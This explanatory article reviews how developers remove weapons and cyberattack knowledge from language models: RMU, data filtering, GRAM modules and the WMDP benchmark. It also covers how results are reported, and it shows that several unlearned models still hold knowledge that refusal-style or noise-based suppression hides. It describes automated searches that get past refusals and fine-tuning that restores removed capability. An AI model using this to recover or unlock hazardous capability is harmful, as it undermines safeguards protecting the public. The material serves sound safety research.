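# Thresholds and certification for dangerous capability that remains after AI unlearning

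## What is left when a dangerous capability is removed from a model?

Capability removal means taking a particular dangerous ability out of an artificial intelligence model while keeping the rest of the model useful. Developers worry most about models helping with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and with attacks on computer systems. These models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use. The virology that helps one person make a vaccine can help another build a pathogen, so a developer cannot simply leave out everything that could be misused. No current method removes all of a dangerous ability and nothing else. A model's residual capability is the dangerous ability that remains after removal or can be restored with little effort.

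### Why a subject is not a file

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm measures the error (the "loss") and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After billions of tokens, the model can answer questions about viruses, but it has no separate entry for them, because text about viruses changed many of the same parameters as text about cookery and statistics. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a research post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes knowledge as ordinarily "diffusing across the whole network".

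A model has no record of where it stores its knowledge of a subject such as virology. Anyone who wants to remove that knowledge has to change parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, and then infer from the model's behaviour whether the knowledge is gone. Deleting a file is simpler because the operating system records where the file begins and ends, and anyone can check afterwards that the space is empty.

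Most developers have relied on refusal training, which is easier than removing knowledge. They train the finished model on examples in which it declines harmful requests, and they often add classifiers, smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Neither method removes the stored knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, compared refusal with removal on a model with 34 billion parameters. The model refused two hazardous questions, one on biology and one on hacking, until an automated search found wording that got past the refusal in fewer than 50 steps. They ran the same search for 2,500 steps, over seven hours on one processor, against a copy from which they had tried to remove the knowledge, and it produced only gibberish. The result is good evidence that refusal training can leave dangerous knowledge recoverable, but two questions and one kind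 of attack are thin evidence that the removal was sound.

### Unlearning, filtering and deletable modules

Unlearning works on a model that has already finished training. The developer changes its parameters so that it loses a chosen subject, the forget domain, and keeps everything else, the retain domain. The best-known example is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with the test they used to judge it. RMU acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as text passes through its layers. Write h(x) for the original model's activations on a text x at one chosen layer, and h′(x) for those of the copy under modification. Training then minimises the sum of two quantities:

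- forget loss = the average of ‖h′(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous texts
- retain loss = the average of ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖² over harmless texts, multiplied by a weight α

Here u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c sets how far to push along it. The forget loss drives the model's internal response to hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector, so the later layers receive no useful information. The retain loss penalises any drift from the original response to ordinary text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the team set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and changed only the chosen layer and the two before it.

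In CUT, an earlier version of RMU, Li and colleagues steered activations in a direction they took to represent the absence of knowledge. They computed it by comparing the model's response to "You are a novice" at some subject with its response to "You are an expert". They later found that the direction hardly mattered. CUT had worked because it inflated the activations, and a random direction of the same size, like the one RMU uses, worked just as well. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text. It is doubtful whether this erases the knowledge, and the method's design does not guarantee that it does.

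The choice of harmless text also affected what the model lost. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers to use as this text, but these risked reteaching the model the forgotten material, and general Wikipedia text worked better. But with Wikipedia text, the model lost introductory virology and basic computer security along with the hazardous material.

Data filtering acts before training instead. The developer drops the documents on a dangerous subject from the training data and trains on the rest. Because the resulting model never saw those documents, researchers use it as a filtered reference model, the standard against which they compare cheaper removal methods. It is hard to decide what to drop and to find all of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested two filters for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter cut only the articles that a classifier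 labelled as biology, and the strict one also cut medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. A weak filter misses the virology in a medical article, but a strict one removes most of medicine along with it. Filtering is also inflexible, because a developer who wants one model for the public and another for a vetted virology laboratory must pay for two training runs.

Deletable modules are an attempt to get the effect of filtering from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed version, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the research company AE Studio built with collaborators at Anthropic. Each layer of a standard model contains a block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a batch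 of virology text, the shared network and the virology module make the prediction together, but the correction mostly updates the module, so virology knowledge gathers there. After training, the developer can delete the module for ordinary users and keep it for approved ones. Four modules give sixteen possible configurations.

The word "chiefly" matters in that description because the shared weights can also learn some virology. In Anthropic's plain-language account, the shared weights are frozen while a module learns. In the paper, Roland and colleagues let a virology batch update the shared weights too with an adjustable probability, which they set to one half in their experiment on realistic data. Raising this probability makes the model better at virology when the module is present but leaves more virology behind when it is removed, so some of the residue is a design choice.

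GRAM's modules work better than filtering when labels are imperfect. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered model learned the unlabelled virology along with everything else. In GRAM, much of it still seemed to collect in the virology module, presumably because that module was already best suited to it. With complete labels, GRAM removed capability about as well as filtering did. The largest model in these tests had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the team does not know how the separation would hold up under the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its released models.

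### The WMDP questions

To check whether any of these methods has removed weapons knowledge, researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its 57 authors came from the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit), the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and more than a dozen universities, and it cost over $200,000 to make. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. A model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

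Li and colleagues started with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, these run from choosing an agent, through designing, building and testing it, to releasing it. In cybersecurity, they run from scouting a target to keeping control of it. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, 1,242 are about finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, because the team judged that this stage often takes the most skill.

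The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. The team reasoned that a model that has lost these has probably lost what depends on them. None of the questions covers how to make a weapon, because a public list of such questions with their answers would help an attacker. The team also excluded any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls.

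Li and colleagues tested the proxy with 122 biology questions they had excluded from WMDP as too sensitive to publish. They put these privately to a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RMU, and both times its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions. This supports the view that WMDP tracks knowledge of more hazardous facts of the same kind. It is weaker support for the view that WMDP tracks the ability to help someone build a weapon, since the private questions came from the same source and also tested recall. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together into a plan. A pass mark based on low scores would therefore depend on an inference that is likely but not certain to hold.

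The test has also changed since its release. Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, listed 4,157 questions. According to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, in April 2024 the maintainers removed cybersecurity questions that were too long to run conveniently and biology questions with too little potential for misuse. Scores from the first weeks are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones. WMDP remains in use, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, an unlearning paper from July 2026, includes it among the standard benchmarks.

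### What "residual" can mean

The narrowest meaning of residual capability, and the easiest to test, is what a model shows when prompted, which is what a WMDP score measures. A model can score badly on such a test and still hold the knowledge in its weights, as a refusing model does. This is called suppression. A model whose weights no longer hold the knowledge in usable form may still be able to regain it, either through further training or by inferring it from related knowledge that was not removed. Because the capability can seem to be gone by one of these measures and not by another, a claim that a method removed 90% of it means little unless the measure is specified.

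*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that the last kind of residue will be hard to remove. Unlearning began as a privacy technique for removing a particular person's records from a model. Barez and colleagues consider privacy its most promising use because the target is so definite. General knowledge is harder to remove, because many documents each contributed a little of it. Knowledge that is harmful only when certain people use it is harder still. Capabilities are the hardest because, on their account, a capability arises from the interaction of many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, and no particular training document is responsible for it. A model that has lost every text on software exploits still retains general reasoning and knowledge of networking and programming, which the developer cannot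 remove, and it might reassemble an exploit from those.

Removing a capability completely may not be desirable, because a model with no understanding of security flaws may be unable to recognise and avoid them in the code it writes, and may be worse at judging which requests are dangerous.

Barez and colleagues mostly say that models "may" reconstruct what they lost, without measuring how often this happens or how capable a model has to be. Roland and colleagues measured something related on a small scale. They trained a model of 26 million parameters on children's stories, leaving out the category "A Deadline or Time Limit". It still predicted such stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did about 65% of the way through its training. Other stories can evidently teach a model most of what it needs to predict one about a deadline. The results were more encouraging with realistic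 data and larger models, where the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects grew with model size. The team guesses that larger models gain more from specialist text that nothing else can replace.

That result does not address the concern of Barez and colleagues that a model could reconstruct what was removed. Predicting the next word of a virology paper depends on having seen virology papers. Solving a virology problem by reasoning from general biology is a different skill. Models with 5 billion parameters are weak at it, and the strongest current models are much better. Larger models could therefore be more able to reconstruct the removed capability, even as the prediction gap widens.

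### Published weights and served models

How much the remaining capability matters depends on who holds the weights. Most of the best-known models run on the developer's computers, and users send requests over the internet. If removal turns out to be incomplete, the developer still has refusals, classifiers and logs of users' requests, and can close accounts or quickly replace the model with a better version. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this setting. Some developers let customers train these models further, and a customer could use this to restore hazardous knowledge, but the developer can run unlearning again before the altered model answers any requests. The developer can also keep the full model available to security professionals and virologists whose identity and purpose it has checked, which reduces the loss to legitimate work.

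An open-weight model is one whose parameters are published for anyone to download. Once copies are out, the developer cannot recall them, monitor their use or add safeguards to them. Users can remove the model's refusals and train it on whatever they like. Li and colleagues also tested this case and reported that further training on cybersecurity text restored what RMU had removed, so RMU did not reduce the risk from open-weight models. The capability that a served model shows under determined questioning is therefore a fair first approximation of its danger. The danger of an open-weight model depends on what capability someone can regain from it, and with what resources, for as long as copies circulate.

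A pass mark matters more for published weights because the developer can't correct a bad guess after release, as they could if they only served the model. That developer needs a threshold, a level fixed in advance that settles whether the model may be released, and some form of certification, a documented finding that the model meets it. Research on removal methods has described ideals instead. For Roland and colleagues, a perfect result would be a model that predicts text on the forbidden subject no better than one at the very start of training, and even their filtered models fall well short of that. Li and colleagues set out to lower WMDP accuracy while holding other scores steady, but named no score at which a model would count as safe. This leaves open how small the remaining capability must be and who could attest to it.

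## How do removal methods report their results?

Researchers report what is left after capability removal in several different units. One experiment can look like a small change in one unit and a large change in another, so a pass mark means nothing until someone names its unit. Most results start from accuracy on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP. Call the accuracy before removal a₀ and the accuracy after it a₁. Chance level, the score from guessing, is c, which is 25% when every question has four options. If researchers have also trained a filtered reference model, call its accuracy r. The common units are then:

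- raw accuracy = a₁
- drop in percentage points = a₀ − a₁
- drop relative to the raw score = (a₀ − a₁) ÷ a₀
- above-chance reduction = (a₀ − a₁) ÷ (a₀ − c)
- distance from chance = a₁ − c
- gap to a filtered reference model = a₁ − r

Roland and colleagues report results for GRAM in another unit, the compute ratio, which is based on how well a model predicts text and needs no test questions.

Subtracting chance helps show how much of its knowledge a model has lost. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with a chance score of c. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c). The (1 − c) cancels when we compare k before and after removal, so the above-chance reduction is the share of known answers that the model has lost. If chance is 25%, a model that falls from 45% to 35% has lost half of what it knew, although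 its raw score has fallen by less than a quarter. Real models fit this description only roughly. For example, a model that can rule out two of four options and guess between the other two will score 50% on questions whose answers it doesn't know.

### One result in three units

Anthropic's data-filtering experiment shows how much the units of reported results can differ. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. They had no labelled documents for testing a classifier that would find this text, so they generated some. A Claude model wrote harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test. A version of the model without the usual refusals wrote harmful documents by answering WMDP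 questions.

The team tried six kinds of classifier, ranging from a list of dangerous terms to a large model with written instructions on what counts as harmful. The large model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Running the large model over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a far smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

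Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and the other on data without the documents that the classifier had scored above a cut-off. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. Any difference between the two should therefore come from the content of the training data rather than the amount.

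Classifier scores poorly predicted how well the filters worked. When the team added the large model as a second check on the small one's flags, the filtered model scored slightly higher on WMDP than its unfiltered counterpart. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Adding the list of dangerous terms didn't consistently help either, so they used only the small classifier.

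Filtering with a cut-off of 0.939 lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. This fall can be reported as 2.9 percentage points, as 8.6% of the raw score (2.9 ÷ 33.7), or as 33% of the score above the 25% expected by chance (2.9 ÷ 8.7). All three figures are correct. Chen and colleagues give the 33% figure in their summary and explain how they calculated it. If we assume that each model either knew an answer or guessed at random, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%.

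Above-chance reduction is the best of the three for judging the filter, because it leaves out the points that any model would get by guessing. But the 33% figure alone doesn't show that the unfiltered model was already within nine points of chance, or that each score has a margin of 0.4 points. The team also chose the filter and the cut-off using the same tests it then reported, which probably inflates the figure slightly.

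The claim that filtering did no harm elsewhere relies on two different scales. For MMLU, including its chemistry and biology questions, Chen and colleagues used the same above-chance formula as for WMDP, so those comparisons are fair. For prose and code, they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and defined the score as 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to its twin's. A 1% rise in perplexity therefore gives a score of 0.99. That looks negligible next to a 33% fall in the score for test answers, but nobody has shown that 1% on one scale is equivalent to 1% on the other.

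The cut-off of 0.939 applies to documents and is not a safety threshold. The pipeline dropped any document with a higher harmfulness score. A lower cut-off drops more documents and loses more useful knowledge, mostly in chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues plotted the trade-off between removing harmful knowledge and keeping useful knowledge at several cut-offs. They picked one where WMDP accuracy had fallen to 30.8% and the harmless tests showed no significant drop. They suggest that developers choose the cut-off to suit the use, but they did not ask what WMDP score would be low enough to be safe.

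### RMU and the methods of 2026

Li and colleagues published RMU's scores in 2024, and these are still used as a baseline in later papers. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reprints the cybersecurity results for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters. RMU lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 28.2%, which removed 14.9 of the 18.1 points above chance, or 82%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 58.9% to 57.5%. MMLU questions also have four options, so the same formula gives a 4% loss of general knowledge.

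Measuring both losses as a share of the above-chance score shows why RMU stood out at the time. SCRUB, another unlearning method in that comparison, removed 21% of that score on cybersecurity and 23% on MMLU, so it reduced both by about the same proportion. LLMU did worse, removing 20% on cybersecurity and 42% on MMLU.

Turani and colleagues compare these with their own method, GUARD-IT, which does not change the model's weights. A small separate program compares each query with clusters of text on the forbidden subject. If the query is close enough to a cluster, GUARD-IT rotates the model's activations at one early layer away from the direction associated with that cluster. Otherwise, the model runs normally. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell to 26.5%, a 92% reduction in above-chance accuracy, while MMLU fell only to 58.05%. GUARD-IT's lead over RMU may not be meaningful, because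 it is less than two percentage points of raw accuracy and the two scores come from different teams' test runs. More importantly, the weights still contain all the original knowledge, and Turani and colleagues say that anyone with access to them can recover the original model. They recommend GUARD-IT only for models that the developer serves. A method can therefore achieve a 92% reduction by suppressing knowledge without removing any of it.

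Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, report results in different units. RepSelect is an unlearning method that avoids changing the directions in a model's weights that hazardous and ordinary text share most. Its main score is the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer, measured after someone has tried to retrain the knowledge back in. They report that this probability falls 4 to 40 times further than with the best rival method. This multiple depends heavily on the rival, and even a large one may describe a small fall if the rival barely lowers the score. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had disturbed the model's ordinary predictions by a fixed small amount, and within that limit RMU and another rival, NPO, barely moved the score on biology.

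One test of RepSelect measures accuracy on WMDP biology with five example questions and answers in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.7% before unlearning and 0.1% after. The above-chance formula turns that into a reduction of 193%, which is meaningless. The unmodified Qwen3.5-9B scored only 16.3% on the same test, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the floor of this measure must be near zero, not 25%.

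Probabilities per token are also hard to interpret because they compound. On a dataset about animal abuse, RepSelect lowered the probability by 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that a 50-token answer would then keep only 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its original probability. The same result can therefore be reported as a 13% reduction per token or a 99.9% reduction per answer. The larger figure assumes that every token's probability falls by the same proportion. It also covers only one exact wording, while a person misusing a model would accept any wording that conveyed the content.

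| Method | Source | WMDP questions | Before | After | Above-chance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Chen and colleagues | Weapons subjects | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| RMU | Li and colleagues | Cybersecurity | 43.1% | 28.2% | 82% |
| GUARD-IT | Turani and colleagues | Cybersecurity | 43.1% | 26.5% | 92% |
| RepSelect | Sondej and colleagues | Biology, with five examples in the prompt | 51.7% | 0.1% | Does not convert |

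None of these four comes with a WMDP score below which the model would pass. Sondej and colleagues do set a limit in advance, but only on damage to the model's useful abilities. They stop unlearning when the model's predictions on Wikipedia text have drifted from the original's by 0.01 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Turani and colleagues do apply a pass mark on TOFU, a privacy benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The unlearned model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference (p > 0.05) between its answers and those of a model that never trained on the authors to be forgotten. GUARD-IT passed when it had to forget 1% of the authors, with p-values from 0.63 to 0.92 on three sizes of Llama model, but failed at 5%. A method called PDU also passed at 1% on the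 middle-sized model (p = 0.58), although Turani and colleagues found that its output had degenerated into near-gibberish. A broken model can pass because the test compares only the relative probabilities of right and wrong answers.

TOFU's pass mark is a version of the gap to a filtered reference model, and an unlearned model can score above or below that reference. In MUSE, a benchmark that uses real news articles, the original model scored 63.9 on recalling their content. A model retrained without the articles still scored 33.1, presumably because some of the answers can be worked out or found elsewhere. GUARD-IT brought the score down to 0.7. Scoring so far below the reference is a fault when the data is private, because unnatural ignorance can reveal what a developer removed, but a developer might welcome it for weapons knowledge. A pass mark borrowed from privacy research would need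 rethinking on this point before anyone used it for dangerous capabilities.

### GRAM and the compute ratio

Multiple-choice tests are of little use for small experimental models, which score near chance on hard questions whatever their training data. Roland and colleagues therefore built a measure from prediction loss for models with as few as 26 million parameters. Interpreting it requires knowing how GRAM works.

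Write E₁ for the shared core block of neurons in a GRAM layer, and E₂ to E_N for the modules beside it. The layer adds up their outputs:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the input to the layer, and each m is a switch, set to 1 or 0. Deleting a module after training has the same effect as fixing its switch at 0. In the experiments on realistic data, each module was a tenth of the width of the core block. During a batch of virology text, only the virology switch is on. During general text, all the switches are usually off, but in one batch out of five a randomly chosen module is switched on so that the core learns to work with or without an active module.

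Developers have to choose carefully how often a module is active during training on general data. When Roland and colleagues kept a module active on every general batch in a test on children's stories, the core came to depend on the modules and performed much worse without them. They also tried switch settings between 0 and 1 after training. Performance on the module's subject rose smoothly with the setting, while general performance stayed level. A developer could therefore tune a GRAM model to a target level of residual capability, but no one has set such a target.

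The compute ratio compares a model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size that has trained on all the data. While the baseline trains, the team records its loss on, say, virology about a hundred times and fits a curve to the results:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps so far and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit. Running the curve backwards turns any loss into a number of steps. The compute ratio is the number of steps at which the baseline reached the other model's loss, divided by the number that matches the baseline's own final loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts virology text as well as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means that it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. Developers want a ratio near 1 on subjects they keep and near 0 on subjects they remove.

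Roland and colleagues first tested this on the children's stories, with four story topics as the removable subjects. They compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, which unlearns after training by pushing the model towards uniform guesses on the forbidden text. The last column gives the ratio on removed topics after the team briefly retrained each model on a small sample of text on those topics.

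| Method | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matches filtering within the margins of error. MaxEnt looks only somewhat worse until the fine-tuning, which returns it almost to the baseline.

For the realistic test, the team trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on the kept and removed subjects. With its module in place, the GRAM model reached about 0.98 on virology. After fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, the removal remained largely effective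 with GRAM and filtering, but MaxEnt returned most of the way to the baseline.

In a single run of a smaller model, with 200 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.69 on removed subjects and 1.11 on kept ones, which is better than the baseline. At 400 million parameters with half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. A filtered model can be a poor standard when the filter misses this much, because a method could match it exactly and still leave much of what it was meant to remove.

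### How much remains at a ratio of 0.61?

Deleting GRAM's module for the story topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" left a compute ratio of 0.61, one of its best results on the stories. The ratio measures training time, so this doesn't mean that 61% of the capability remains. Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so the ratio magnifies small differences late in training. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1 and s₀ is negligible. A ratio of 0.61 then corresponds to a loss only 5% above the baseline's, and a loss 20% above it gives a ratio of 0.16. Roland and colleagues regard this magnification as an advantage because the last small gains take the most compute.

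A ratio of zero is not a realistic target either. The filtered model, which was trained without deadline stories, still reached 0.65, slightly above GRAM's 0.61. GRAM therefore left no more on this topic than filtering did, and what remains is mostly general knowledge of children's stories. The team's samples are consistent with this. Given the opening of a story about a boy with ten minutes to go before a fireworks show, GRAM with its deadline module deleted wrote fluently about the boy's favourite firework but dropped the time pressure. This is only one story, which the team chose as an illustration, but it suggests that a model can lose what is distinctive about a subject while its ratio stays well above a half.

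The same reasoning gives less reassurance about virology. Roland and colleagues found that, in single sentences from the scientific subjects, deleting a module raised the loss mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission" and hardly at all on ordinary words. Ordinary words make up most of any text, so they dominate the average loss. A ratio of 0.69 could therefore mean that the model has lost nearly all the specialist content or kept a useful part of it. Telling which would require measuring the loss on specialist terms separately, or testing what the model can do with them.

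### Floors, averages and starting points

Lower accuracy indicates more forgetting only until it reaches the level of chance. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, give a score of 14.2 on economics questions, from an auxiliary task of WMDP, as an example of the strongest forgetting. If these are four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25. A lower score means either that the model often fails to give a valid answer or that it picks wrong answers more often than a guesser would, and consistently avoiding the right answer takes some knowledge of it. Even a score of 25 doesn't show that a model has lost all the knowledge, because a model that has lost just enough to fail these questions would score the same.

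An average over many questions also gives them all equal weight, however dangerous their content. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 3.2 points above chance on 1,987 cybersecurity questions. If it guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, it could still answer about 85. The score would be the same whether those 85 were all about harmless background facts or all about writing working exploits. Removal can also be uneven across topics. In GRAM's results on the stories, the ratio averaged 0.77 across the removed topics but was 0.61 for the deadline topic, so the other three must have averaged around 0.82. A limit on the average would let a developer offset one badly removed topic with three well removed ones.

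How much a percentage reduction leaves behind also depends on how much the model knew to begin with. SSD, another unlearning method in the RMU comparison, removed 45% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance score on cybersecurity and left it 10 points above chance. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic removed only 33%, but their filtered model ended 5.8 points above chance because it had started much lower. The two results come from different questions, but on any test a larger percentage reduction can leave more behind if the model started higher. A model that started at 80% and lost 33% of its above-chance score would still get about 62% of the answers right, about twice the score of Chen and colleagues' model after the same percentage reduction.

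The compute ratio has this problem, and it grows with scale because the baseline is always a model of the same size. As Roland and colleagues went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio on the removed subjects fell, which they count as encouraging. But the baselines were improving too, and they note in their summary for general readers that the bigger models were still better, in absolute terms, at the capabilities they were supposed to have lost. A developer who set a maximum compute ratio could therefore meet it with each new model while the models became more capable in the removed subjects.

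## Does a low test score show that the capability is gone?

Using above-chance reduction to measure unlearning assumes that a wrong answer indicates that the model does not know the right one. But unlearning can also lower a score by preventing the model from using knowledge it still has. The percentages in published results would then measure how much of the knowledge was suppressed rather than how much was removed.

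### Choosing a letter and ranking the full answer

On a standard WMDP test, the model reads a question and four options labelled A to D. The evaluator counts the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. To answer correctly, the model has to recall the fact, match it to an option, keep track of that option's letter and output it. A fault at any of these steps produces the same wrong answer as ignorance would. If unlearning makes a model choose B on every question about hacking, it will score about 25% on those questions whatever it knows.

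An evaluator can also leave out the letters. The model then sees only the question, and the evaluator computes how probable the model finds the full text of each option. For an answer made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, this is:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives long answers low scores just because they are long, so evaluators often average the logarithms of those probabilities instead. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. With four options per question, random guessing would still get a quarter of the questions right.

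A harmless example with invented numbers shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 60% and "Sydney" 5%. After unlearning Australian geography, it gives Canberra 0.3% and Sydney 0.1%, and it nearly always replies with nonsense. It may well score at chance when it has to choose a letter, but Canberra still ranks first, with three times the probability of Sydney. If the correct answer keeps ranking first over hundreds of questions, the model must have kept some trace of the answers. Ranking is sensitive to hidden knowledge because it ignores how small the probabilities have become, but for the same reason, a first place is not evidence that the model would ever give the answer unprompted.

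### Twenty-three unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap compared the two ways of scoring in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They used WMDP's cybersecurity questions to test 23 publicly available checkpoints (saved versions of models) that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity.

When the models answered by choosing a letter, they seemed to have lost the knowledge, since their accuracy had dropped towards chance while general performance had held up. But when Shone and Dunlap ranked the full answers, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still put the correct one first on most of the questions that the original model had got right, according to the news site Infobae. A model that had lost the knowledge would put the correct answer first on about a quarter of the questions, or somewhat more, because general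 knowledge and the wording of the options give some answers away. Scoring a filtered reference model in the same way would show how large this effect is. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, since "most" means at least twice the guessing rate.

The other nine checkpoints may not have lost the knowledge either. After unlearning with K-FADE or CUT, RMU's predecessor, the correct answer ranked first on only 32% to 47% of questions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026) that Shone and Dunlap then raised this to between 72% and 84% without retraining the models. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights, although the ranking test had not detected it.

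### Interference and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap also examined the models' neurons and found two ways in which unlearning had lowered the scores. The methods that did best on the letter test worked like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular kind of input. After unlearning, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before, but stayed weak on other text. Their output added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. RMU would be expected to have this effect because it inflates the model's activations on hazardous text.

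Four other methods suppressed the answer later in the calculation. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so the model gets worse at predicting the forbidden text. NPO and its simpler variant SimNPO penalise the model for giving the forbidden answers, and TAR is meant to make a model resist later tampering. In checkpoints from these methods, the middle layers still seemed to compute the answer, and the last layers then suppressed it. Neurons already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, as 凤凰网 reports, and hundreds of times stronger with TAR. The damage therefore spread to ordinary text as well.

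Current benchmarks favour interference because a method scores well if it lowers scores on hazardous questions and leaves all other scores alone, which is what noise triggered by a hazardous subject does. Shone and Dunlap argue that a method that erased the knowledge might do worse on these tests. Knowledge of cyberattacks is connected to other subjects, so deleting it could damage information that the developer wanted to keep.

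Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives a small example of such a connection. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds the word "John" both to answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Single facts also depend on many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested, making the model lose the fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When they disrupted the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A model that has lost a fact would be expected to give a plausible substitute like this, but in the 14 checkpoints the correct answer mostly stayed ranked first.

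Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and they studied public research checkpoints, not Anthropic's commercial models. The business magazine Inc. Russia rightly points out that the results cover only the models and methods in the study and do not prove that complete removal is impossible. But Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the data chosen for removal. They suggest separating hazardous knowledge during training, the approach behind GRAM.

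### Forgotten facts under varied questions

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft looked for hidden knowledge by changing the questions, as described in the Microsoft Research blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026). The study concerns facts about invented people, not weapons knowledge, so it is evidence about how well the tests work rather than how dangerous any model is.

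In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They then used NPO, SimNPO, RMU or AltPO to make it forget two of these authors, the subjects of 40 TOFU questions. AltPO also rewards the model for giving plausible alternative answers.

The standard score was Forget Quality, TOFU's statistical comparison with a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means the comparison found almost no difference. For the second score, another model wrote prompts to draw out the facts and rewrote them when they failed. It used eight styles of prompt, including direct questions, role-play and multiple choice. An automated judge marked each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a mark above 0.2 counted as a success.

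| Method | Forget Quality | Success with direct questions | Success with multiple choice | Average success over eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

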